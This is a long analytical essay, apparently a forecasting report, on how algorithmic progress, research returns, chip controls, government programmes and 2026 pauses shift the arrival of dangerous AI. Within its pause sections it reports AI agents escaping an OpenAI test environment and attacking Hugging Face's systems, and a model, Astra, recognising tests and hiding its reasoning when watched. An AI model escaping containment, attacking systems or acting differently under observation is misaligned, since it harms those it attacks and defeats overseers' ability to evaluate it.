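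Some estimates are higher still because they measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, finds that this compute fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Developers who are catching up have an advantage over those at the frontier because they can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a practice called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with only 3% as much training compute.

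Distillation saves compute only after somebody has trained the teacher model. A forecaster estimating when the first laboratory will reach a dangerous capability should therefore exclude distillation and use a lower rate. The higher rates are better for estimating how soon others will follow. In the earlier example, a company with a hundredth of the leader's budget was about three years behind. If efficiency for followers rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, the delay shrinks to 1.7 years.

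### Gains that depend on scale

Even for pioneers, some of the measured gain may not come from new ideas. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Others they found in the literature explained less than another tenfold, leaving a gain of more than 200-fold unexplained.

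Much of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied the size of the training run. Two changes improve efficiency more as compute grows: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. So if a developer adopts the transformer and keeps buying more chips, measured efficiency keeps rising even without new ideas.

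In the experiments, the transformer's advantage roughly quadrupled while compute rose 30-fold, so it grew about as fast as compute to the power 0.42. As a rough estimate, with training compute growing fivefold a year, the earlier switch to transformers would alone add about twofold a year (5^0.42) to measured efficiency. If the measured total is threefold, newer ideas would account for only about 1.5-fold. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach later used another method and got a similar figure, about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and the model's size stay fixed.

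This calculation assumes that the pattern continues far beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues themselves extrapolated by a factor of about 100,000, to 10²³ FLOP, which Ho's essay for Epoch AI calls "heroically extrapolating". Ho still thinks scale explains a good part of the gain, but he doubts it explains everything, because models improved a great deal in the year before he wrote, though training compute grew little. His other explanation, better training data, fits that improvement more closely. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such data.

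The cause of the gains makes little difference to a forecast in which training compute keeps growing at its past rate, because effective compute will rise either way. The cause matters greatly if compute stops growing, since the part of A that depends on scale would then stop as well.

### Byrnes's objections and the cost of GPT-2

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the usual figures are misleading even about the past. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer, add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He thinks Ho and colleagues' faster rate is mostly an artefact of the scale effect.

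He also objects to a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and suspects that it includes some gains twice. Suppose a laboratory buys more chips, and utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the larger network is harder to run. If its engineers then get utilisation back to 60%, they might call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but anyone who multiplies the number of chips by the usual 60% has already included it. The same double counting can happen when engineers adapt their software to a new chip's shorter number formats. Both gains belong in P in the accounting identity.

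Engineering gains of this kind also can't keep multiplying year after year, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and each number needs at least one bit. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a large language model and may have misread Amodei, who has spent years training them. But his warning about double counting holds whoever is right about the total.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. They treat this as the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 per year (700^(1/7)). If some of the time saved came from faster chips, the true gain in efficiency is smaller.

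Byrnes looks at cost instead. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, while nanochat, a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is about 600 times cheaper. Byrnes suggests how the factor might break down:

| Possible source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
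| Engineering optimisations | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

The split is guesswork, but it shows how much the estimated saving depends on what is counted. Leaving out hardware gives a 100-fold saving in compute, or 1.9-fold a year, which falls to 12.5-fold, or 1.4-fold a year, if better data is left out too. Estimates of when a capability will arrive should include better data, because a model that learns from it needs less compute.

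GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, so this comparison barely captures gains that depend on scale, and it doesn't measure post-training at all. Both omissions suggest that progress at the frontier is faster than 1.9-fold a year. At the other extreme, tenfold a year would mean a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Ho points out that the two models' designs don't look all that different.

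A reasonable central estimate is that research at the leading laboratories multiplies effective compute by three each year while their training compute keeps growing, though anything from twofold to tenfold is plausible. If training compute itself grows fivefold a year, a 100-fold gap in effective compute closes in 2.0 years with a twofold annual gain from research, 1.7 years with a threefold gain and 1.2 years with a tenfold gain.

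### The return to research

A growth rate for A describes what happened while laboratories were adding staff and chips very quickly. To say what would happen otherwise, a forecaster needs to know how much of the gain each extra unit of research bought. Economists use an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 work on economic growth, which Tadepalli writes as

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which efficiency improves, R is research input and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. For example, once developers have removed duplicated text from their training data, they have to look for improvements that are harder to find.

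Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). This rate stays constant only if research input grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. Writing g_A and g_R for the growth rates of efficiency and research input, as natural logarithms, the condition is λg_R = βg_A, and so

return to research = λ/β = g_A/g_R

A return of 1 means that doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency. With a return of 2, it quadruples efficiency.

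Research input includes both staff and computing, and nobody knows the right formula for combining them. Cunningham and colleagues average the two inputs' growth rates, weighting each by its share of spending. These shares show how much a 1% rise in each input contributes if the lab spends its money well, so that the last dollar spent on researchers adds as much as the last dollar spent on chips.

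As an illustration, assume that computing makes up two thirds of research costs and grows 3.3-fold a year, the growth rate of the world's AI chip capacity, while staff make up one third and grow 2.5-fold. Research input then grows by

g_R = ⅔ ln 3.3 + ⅓ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.10

or about threefold a year. The assumed shares are plausible. From Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts, R&D computing comes to about 75% of the combined cost of R&D computing and staff at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai, although the staff figures include people who do no research. The shares make little difference anyway, because the two inputs have grown at similar rates.

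The estimate of efficiency growth matters much more:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Basis | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, at fixed data and model size | 0.4 |
| 1.9-fold | Byrnes's split for GPT-2, without hardware | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold | The 700-fold fall for GPT-2 | 0.85 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | Anson Ho's best guess | 2.1 |

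All of these figures are probably too high, especially those in the lower rows, because part of the measured growth came from larger training runs rather than from research. Other methods are about as uncertain. Tadepalli lists published estimates with central values from 0.83, for computer chess, to 1.89, for language models.

The same equation shows what would happen if research budgets stopped growing. The growth in research effort needed to sustain progress, n, is 1.10 here, compared with about 0.07 for chips in the earlier formula for hardware on a flat budget. With λ equal to 1, t years of flat research input would raise efficiency by a factor of (1 + nt)^r, where r is the return. After three years, efficiency would have risen 4.3-fold with a return of 1.0, compared with 27-fold if the old trend had continued. With a return of 2.1, it would have risen 21-fold instead of 1,000-fold.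 Algorithmic progress would slow within a year or two of a spending plateau, much sooner than hardware progress, because it has relied on much faster growth in inputs.

### Can researchers replace experimental compute?

The weighted average works well when staff and computing grow together. It becomes unreliable if one grows much faster than the other, as would happen if AI systems could do researchers' work and suddenly gave a laboratory the equivalent of ten times as many staff. How much faster the research went would depend on whether researchers can make progress without more chips to test their ideas on.

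Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as one can more easily stand in for the other. The table uses a standard production function with the cost shares assumed above and holds computing fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with ten times the researchers | With unlimited researchers |
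|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 1.9 times | 5.1 times |
| 1.0 | 2.2 times | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of researchers would raise output by only half. But the evidence doesn't narrow the elasticity down. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied it using changes in the relative price of staff and computing, but their results were inconclusive, according to a paper they co-wrote with Cunningham and others. Tadepalli says the study's estimates range from no substitution at all to easy substitution.

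There are practical reasons to expect a bottleneck. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small models but fail in large ones, so a laboratory can't skip the expensive large-scale trials. Other ideas would have seemed worthless in a small trial. For example, the training methods behind reasoning models would probably have done little for GPT-2.

One way to estimate what research effort adds is to compare labs that have many chips with labs that have few. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that talent probably couldn't make up for a tenfold gap in computing. A shortage of chips does push researchers towards efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced several. But transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models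 all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of chips.

That record can't separate the effect of computing from the effect of talent, because the companies with the most chips also pay their researchers the most. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could measure what research effort adds by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing. Since that would be expensive, they suggest the laboratory could instead ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people or twice the chips.

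### The test for self-sustaining acceleration

AI systems already do part of the research at the laboratories that build them. Whether this leads to self-sustaining acceleration depends on a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues represent its strength as the product of three numbers:

- the return to research
- the percentage rise in research effort from a given rise in AI capability
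- the rise in capability from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency.

If the product is greater than 1, progress speeds up even when staff and chips stay the same. If it is less than 1, AI still helps, but progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Models gain about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute, each extra point requires the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency to rise by 1/6.5, or about 0.15. With a return to research of 1, research effort must rise by the same amount to keep growth steady. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

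Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. In a survey that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The researchers assume the benefit was close to zero in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and a fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. The researchers conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

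The 15% bar depends on efficiency growing threefold a year. If it grows tenfold, the return to research is 2.1 and the bar drops to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would clear it. If the return is 0.6, the bar rises to 26%. Uncertainty about past efficiency growth alone could therefore reverse the conclusion.

However, 9% is probably far too high. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be 2% to 4% per point. Staff are also only part of research input. If they account for a third of it, making them four times as productive multiplies research output by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is only 3% per point.

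The best reason for caution is that an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point before allowing for the share of staff and about 6% after, just below the lower bar of 7%.

The test also assumes that AI helps equally with every part of the work. If half the cost of training comes from a process AI can't improve, efficiency can only double, even if AI makes the other half free. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the tasks AI does badly.

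### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures that suggest a stronger effect than 3% per point. Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

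Neither result translates directly into research output. Engineers with an AI assistant may write longer code or attempt less valuable projects. Self-reports are unreliable too, since an influential 2025 study found that AI tools reduced engineers' productivity. Tadepalli describes a more systematic effort, in which Anthropic sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. But Anthropic published only totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks still require a person.

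OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in public, so outsiders can see some of the company's code. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors merged code representing a very large amount of effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. This is a useful check because it doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. However, a coding tool isn't a frontier model, and programming faster may not speed up discovery.

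In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100% now. The growth shows that OpenAI finds the models worth running, but without the starting share, outsiders can't tell how much of its research compute they now use.

Cunningham and colleagues give a formula that shows why this missing number matters. If a laboratory divides its money sensibly, the percentage rise in research effort from one extra index point is roughly γ times the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers. γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the present one. Estimates from 2023 imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, the loop would reach the 15% bar only if about half of all R&D spending went on running AI researchers, and at 0.15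 it couldn't reach it. With a return to research of 2.1, the required share would be between a quarter and a half. The estimates of γ are old and may be too low for current models, but a published spending share would still be one of the best early signs of acceleration.

A test by METR suggests that laboratories may not want to spend that much yet. METR had an AI agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose training time human contributors compete to cut. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, then nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 in labour for each 1% increase in speed. The agent's result comes from a single run, so other agents might do better, but it fits the idea that AI quickly finds the easy improvements and leaves the hard ones.

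Tadepalli is more open to acceleration than Cunningham and colleagues, partly because the paper examines the long-run trend rather than whether the loop sustains itself today. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough and each chip to do more research on the tasks AI can already perform. The returns on both must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, so the second, efficiency, is the likely bottleneck.

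When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, acceleration occurred in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability of acceleration, because it depends on how widely the inputs were spread. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If researchers can't substitute for chips, limits on that compute would be the biggest obstacle to acceleration.

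## Allowing for government programmes, controls and pauses

A government or a company can only change when dangerous AI arrives by changing something that the forecast already contains: the money for training, the supply of chips, the number of researchers, or the kinds of work that developers may do. Forecasters often handle politics with a vague adjustment that nobody can check. They decide that there is a "race" with China, or that the public has turned against AI, and move every date by a year or so.

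The forecaster should ask what each decision changes, by how much and for how long. They should also ask what developers will use instead, because the substitute often cancels most of the effect.

### From a decision to a delay

Some decisions change the level of effective compute once. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a one-off change by a factor k moves the date when it reaches a threshold by log k / log g years. With tenfold yearly growth, doubling a laboratory's compute brings that date forward by 3.6 months, and halving the compute delays it by the same amount.

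A pause slows growth for a limited time instead. The delay it causes is roughly

D = d(1 − f) + r − c

where d is the length of the pause, f is the fraction of normal progress that continues during it, r is the time lost in restarting and c is the time the laboratory makes up afterwards. Suppose a laboratory stops its large training runs for six months, but its other research still delivers half the usual progress. The delay is three months. If it then restarts with a bigger cluster than it would otherwise have used, and makes up one of those months, the delay is two.

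This is the delay for one laboratory. A pause there can delay the first arrival of dangerous AI anywhere by at most that laboratory's lead over its closest rival, because after that the rival gets there first.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the top one was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024), a reposted news report, notes that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. Forecasters can't use the recommendation because it has no budget.

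Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how much training compute such a project could buy. They assumed that the US government would start the project, pool private companies' AI chips and spend about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Apollo's share, 0.8%, would be about $244 billion a year. Three years of spending at that rate would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A second estimate, based on the trend in Nvidia's sales, was about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and about two years ahead of schedule.

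The "schedule" here assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI has since measured fivefold growth. At that rate, training compute would reach 10,000 times GPT-4's level around the end of 2028 even without the project, so the project would gain only about one year. Two years of extra compute would also bring a dangerous capability less than two years closer. Two years of fourfold growth multiplies compute by 16, and if effective compute grows tenfold a year with the help of better algorithms, it would grow that much in 1.2 years.

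Most of the project's chips would have been bought anyway. Berg and Ho observe that their Apollo-sized budget is in line with what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's hardware, so the government would mainly be redirecting existing purchases. If it tried to buy many more chips, it would push up the price. Private spending has also grown a great deal since they wrote. The largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, almost three times the Apollo figure. Berg and Ho's project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, while OpenAI alone would have the equivalent of about 28 million by the end of 2027 if it kept quadrupling its computing power every year.

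So a national project could still help mostly by concentrating existing compute. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which they count as about a year of scaling. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 suggest a slightly smaller increase, since the five leading American laboratories together had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is a gain of six to seven months. The government could get this gain only once, and a project that stopped serving customers to free more chips would lose the revenue that pays for new chips.

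Electricity could be a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho thought. They estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) and expected the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027 to cover it. But their calculation applies a utilisation of 40%, and a chip running at 40% of its peak speed can still draw most of its full power. At the power consumption Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's GB200, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 22 GW. Later chips will need less power, and the project could spread its training over several sites, but I think electricity could still limit it.

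Berg and Ho list other reasons for doubt. Laboratories test their methods on medium-sized runs before attempting a huge one, and extra money doesn't shorten those tests much. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips.

For smaller programmes, forecasters should make a more basic check of whether the announced money is new. Suppose a government announces $60 billion over five years, but $35 billion of it was already in departmental budgets. The new money is then $5 billion a year. If all of it went to Anthropic, which was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in late 2026, it would raise that budget by an eighth and bring a threshold forward by less than three weeks. Forecasters should apply the same test to the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for AI in science, and to China's state support for its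 AI industry. They should also check how much of the money buys computing for frontier models, since grants for chip factories or scientific data affect a different driver and take longer to have an effect.

### Export controls and China's lag

American export controls make computing more expensive for Chinese laboratories. A laboratory that could buy nothing better than Nvidia's H20 export chip would get about a third as much compute for its money as one buying H100s. If compute grows tenfold a year, that puts it nearly six months behind a rival with the same budget. The effect builds slowly because controls on new sales let laboratories keep the chips they already own.

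Six months is close to the actual gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States. But the match is only weak evidence of how well the controls work, because Chinese laboratories may also have less money, which would lengthen the gap, and they can smuggle chips, which shortens it.

Chinese developers also save a lot of effort by following closely behind, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. They can train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and buy the same specialised training data more cheaply. Spies can steal secrets, and researchers read each other's blog posts. ChinaTalk estimates that without all this, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the gap in effective compute is about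 3.5-fold with drafting and 13-fold without it.

Export controls therefore mostly affect when a second country or a less careful developer gets a capability. Where Chinese laboratories publish their models' parameters, everyone else gets it at roughly the same time. The controls hardly change when the capability first arrives, which depends on the leading American developers. They could even bring that date slightly closer, because memory and packaging that don't go into chips for China can go into chips that American companies can buy.

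The controls may get tighter. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks there are probably majorities in both parties for restoring and strengthening them and for acting against smuggling. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi lists three such bills that Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Until one of them passes, a forecaster should treat tighter controls as a separate scenario.

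### Limits on data centres

A state can also slow the supply of computing by refusing to connect data centres to the grid, as Texas has done by pausing approvals. The effect on timelines is probably small. If a laboratory had planned to put a fifth of its computing in Texas and found no substitute, the loss would delay a threshold by about five weeks, assuming effective compute grows tenfold a year. In practice, the laboratory could build elsewhere or generate its own power on site. Projects that already have approval would also go ahead, so the shortfall might not appear until 2028 or later.

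National limits would do more, because developers couldn't avoid them by moving to the next state. If new rules added six months to every American project, laboratories would always be six months behind on computing. With computing growing fourfold a year, they would have half as much as otherwise and would reach a given threshold 3.6 months later. This is a low estimate, because research would also slow somewhat. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues worry that a political backlash could lead to broad bans on new data centres, which would be blunter still.

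Projects are getting slower even without new rules. Epoch AI guesses in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. On its figures, this would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. A forecaster who already includes longer lead times should add only the extra time that a regulation causes, to avoid counting the same delay twice.

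### What the 2026 pauses delayed

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI then paused work on Astra, slowed its wider development work and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, the pause in Astra's training lasted a little more than two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer.

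On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January (IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*).

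Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, and thinks it slightly underestimates the delay.

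Both men could be right. Anthropic can lose customers if it releases a model six weeks late, but in the meantime the chips it has ordered keep arriving and its researchers keep finding better methods. The January run can use both. If a later model is the one that crosses the threshold, it may come almost on time. The delay in crossing the threshold would be close to six weeks only if the postponed model would have crossed it and no other laboratory did so during those weeks.

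The transfer of staff might matter more than the postponed run. Suppose the people who move make up a tenth of Anthropic's researchers and stay away for a year. If staff account for a third of research input, as in the earlier example, research input would fall by about 3.5%. Algorithmic progress would then fall nearly two weeks behind over the year, and the date would slip by about six days. This delay is still small, but twice Lifland's figure for the training delay.

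### When a short wait causes a longer delay

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that if a newly trained model advances the company's capabilities, the company must wait 14 days before using it to help develop more powerful models. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

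The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to each new model. Suppose there are four successive models between now and the threshold, and each would normally start helping with research as soon as it is ready. The four waits total 56 days. People and older models continue the research during the waits, but if it goes at half speed, the threshold arrives 28 days late.

For the same reason, the rule has little effect if AI contributes little to research. The previous estimate, that each point on Epoch AI's capability index makes research only about 3% more productive, would imply a much shorter delay than Lifland's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* presents this as an advantage of such rules, because they slow progress most when AI is speeding itself up, so anyone who doubts that this will happen should lose little under them.

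Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates from his model that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. A company that could classify most improvements as minor would lose much less time.

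The effects of a pause can also last longer than planned if researchers leave or a laboratory gives up its place in the queue for chips. These losses belong in r, the restart term.

### Cutting the compute for research

Regulators could instead limit how much compute goes into research. The forum post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8, if a laboratory lost nine tenths of its R&D compute. The baseline is a laboratory whose compute and staff stay constant, so the slowdown would be greater relative to one that is still growing.

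It may seem odd that progress doesn't slow tenfold. At first it does, because the laboratory can put only a tenth as many operations into improving its models. But it keeps the models it has already trained, and it continues to find better algorithms, although more slowly. Each remaining operation therefore becomes more valuable, and progress picks up again until it matches the rate at which algorithms improve. The post's equations lead to a slowdown of

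N = k^((α + β)/(1 + β))

where k is the size of the cut, α is the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If α is two thirds, to match the share of computing in research costs, and the return to research lies between 0.6 and 2.1, a tenfold cut gives a slowdown of 6 to 7.5. That is inside the post's interval. The least certain step is the assumption that α stays the same across such a large cut, since some experiments might become impossible instead of merely slower.

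The AI Futures Project suggests a rule that would produce a cut of about this size. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable, and the project assumes the safety work would unintentionally contribute another 5%. Anthropic used about 60% of its computing budget for R&D in 2025, so a fall to 10% would be a sixfold cut. By the formula, progress would be between four and five times slower, and each year under the rule would delay a threshold by about nine months. Auditors would have to make sure "customers" weren't producing training data for the company.

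A rule that only slows the growth of computing is harder to assess. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Two years of halved growth would then cause a one-year delay. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year despite the slowdown, the delay would be only about six months. The paper tested its model on two families of published AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This is evidence that bigger models handle longer tasks, but it can't show how fast researchers would find new algorithms with fewer chips.

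### The argument over "an extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities and they used that time to make AI safer. He proposed a slowdown rather than a halt, starting with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among democracies and then agreements with other governments.

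The measures so far are unlikely to provide an extra year. At tenfold growth a year, a 100-fold gap would close in two years. Extending that to three years would require holding growth to 4.6-fold a year for the whole period, and extending it to four would require 3.2-fold. Lifland estimates that even the 60 to 90 day waiting period Amodei wants in law would add less than half a year. Limits on research compute could provide a full year, but companies won't accept them unilaterally. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. An agreement to slow down together could break American competition law, and Holland & Knight finds that existing exemptions give only partial protection.

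President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. He said, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also objected, while the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei's proposal. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. That claim has some basis, because Amodei wants to combine the slowdown with restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

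Another complaint is that regulation would protect the companies asking for it. The investor David Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei replied to such critics that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories would slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models and methods to copy. That would weaken Trump's objection, which is strongest if they kept going at the same speed. If American companies held each model back for six more months before release, Chinese developers would lose about six months of material, and the gap might barely change. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing or automated research to remove a good part of the American lead,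 but probably not all of it.

I find this persuasive for a slowdown of a few months but much less so for one of a year or two, because the lead is only six to seven months. Even without any drafting, China would trail by only 13 to 14 months, so a two-year American slowdown would probably require China to slow down too. Holding back releases also doesn't prevent theft, and Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the parameters of American models.

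Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. Under his colleagues' plan, described in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, both countries would pause for a couple of years. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, want the government to start preparing ways to slow automated research and decide later whether to use them.

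OpenAI's experience with Astra gives some support to the view that short pauses improve safety little. Rodriguez reports that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers couldn't say whether it was safe.

Events since Amodei's first essay have changed the prospects for regulation more than they have changed the drivers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Amodei's evaluators, and the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure removes chips or forbids training. Evaluators could make later limits enforceable, although thezvi reports that the laboratories are not giving them full employee access.

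The November elections may matter more. Wiblin expects the Democrats to have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding the president's veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would also need the votes of up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks that would be hard to achieve at present, though he expects Congress to pass narrower measures.

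A forecaster who gives a strict law a one-in-five chance of passing should make separate forecasts for the law passing and failing, each with its own growth rates, rather than add a fifth of the law's delay to every date.

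## Turning the trends into a range of dates

Once a forecaster has a growth rate for each driver, a first estimate takes one line of arithmetic. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, put yearly growth at 1.5-fold for hardware, 2.5-fold for spending and threefold for algorithms, which multiply to 11.25. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. Then

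T = log 1,000 / log 11.25 ≈ 2.9 years

Counted from the end of November 2026, that is autumn 2029.

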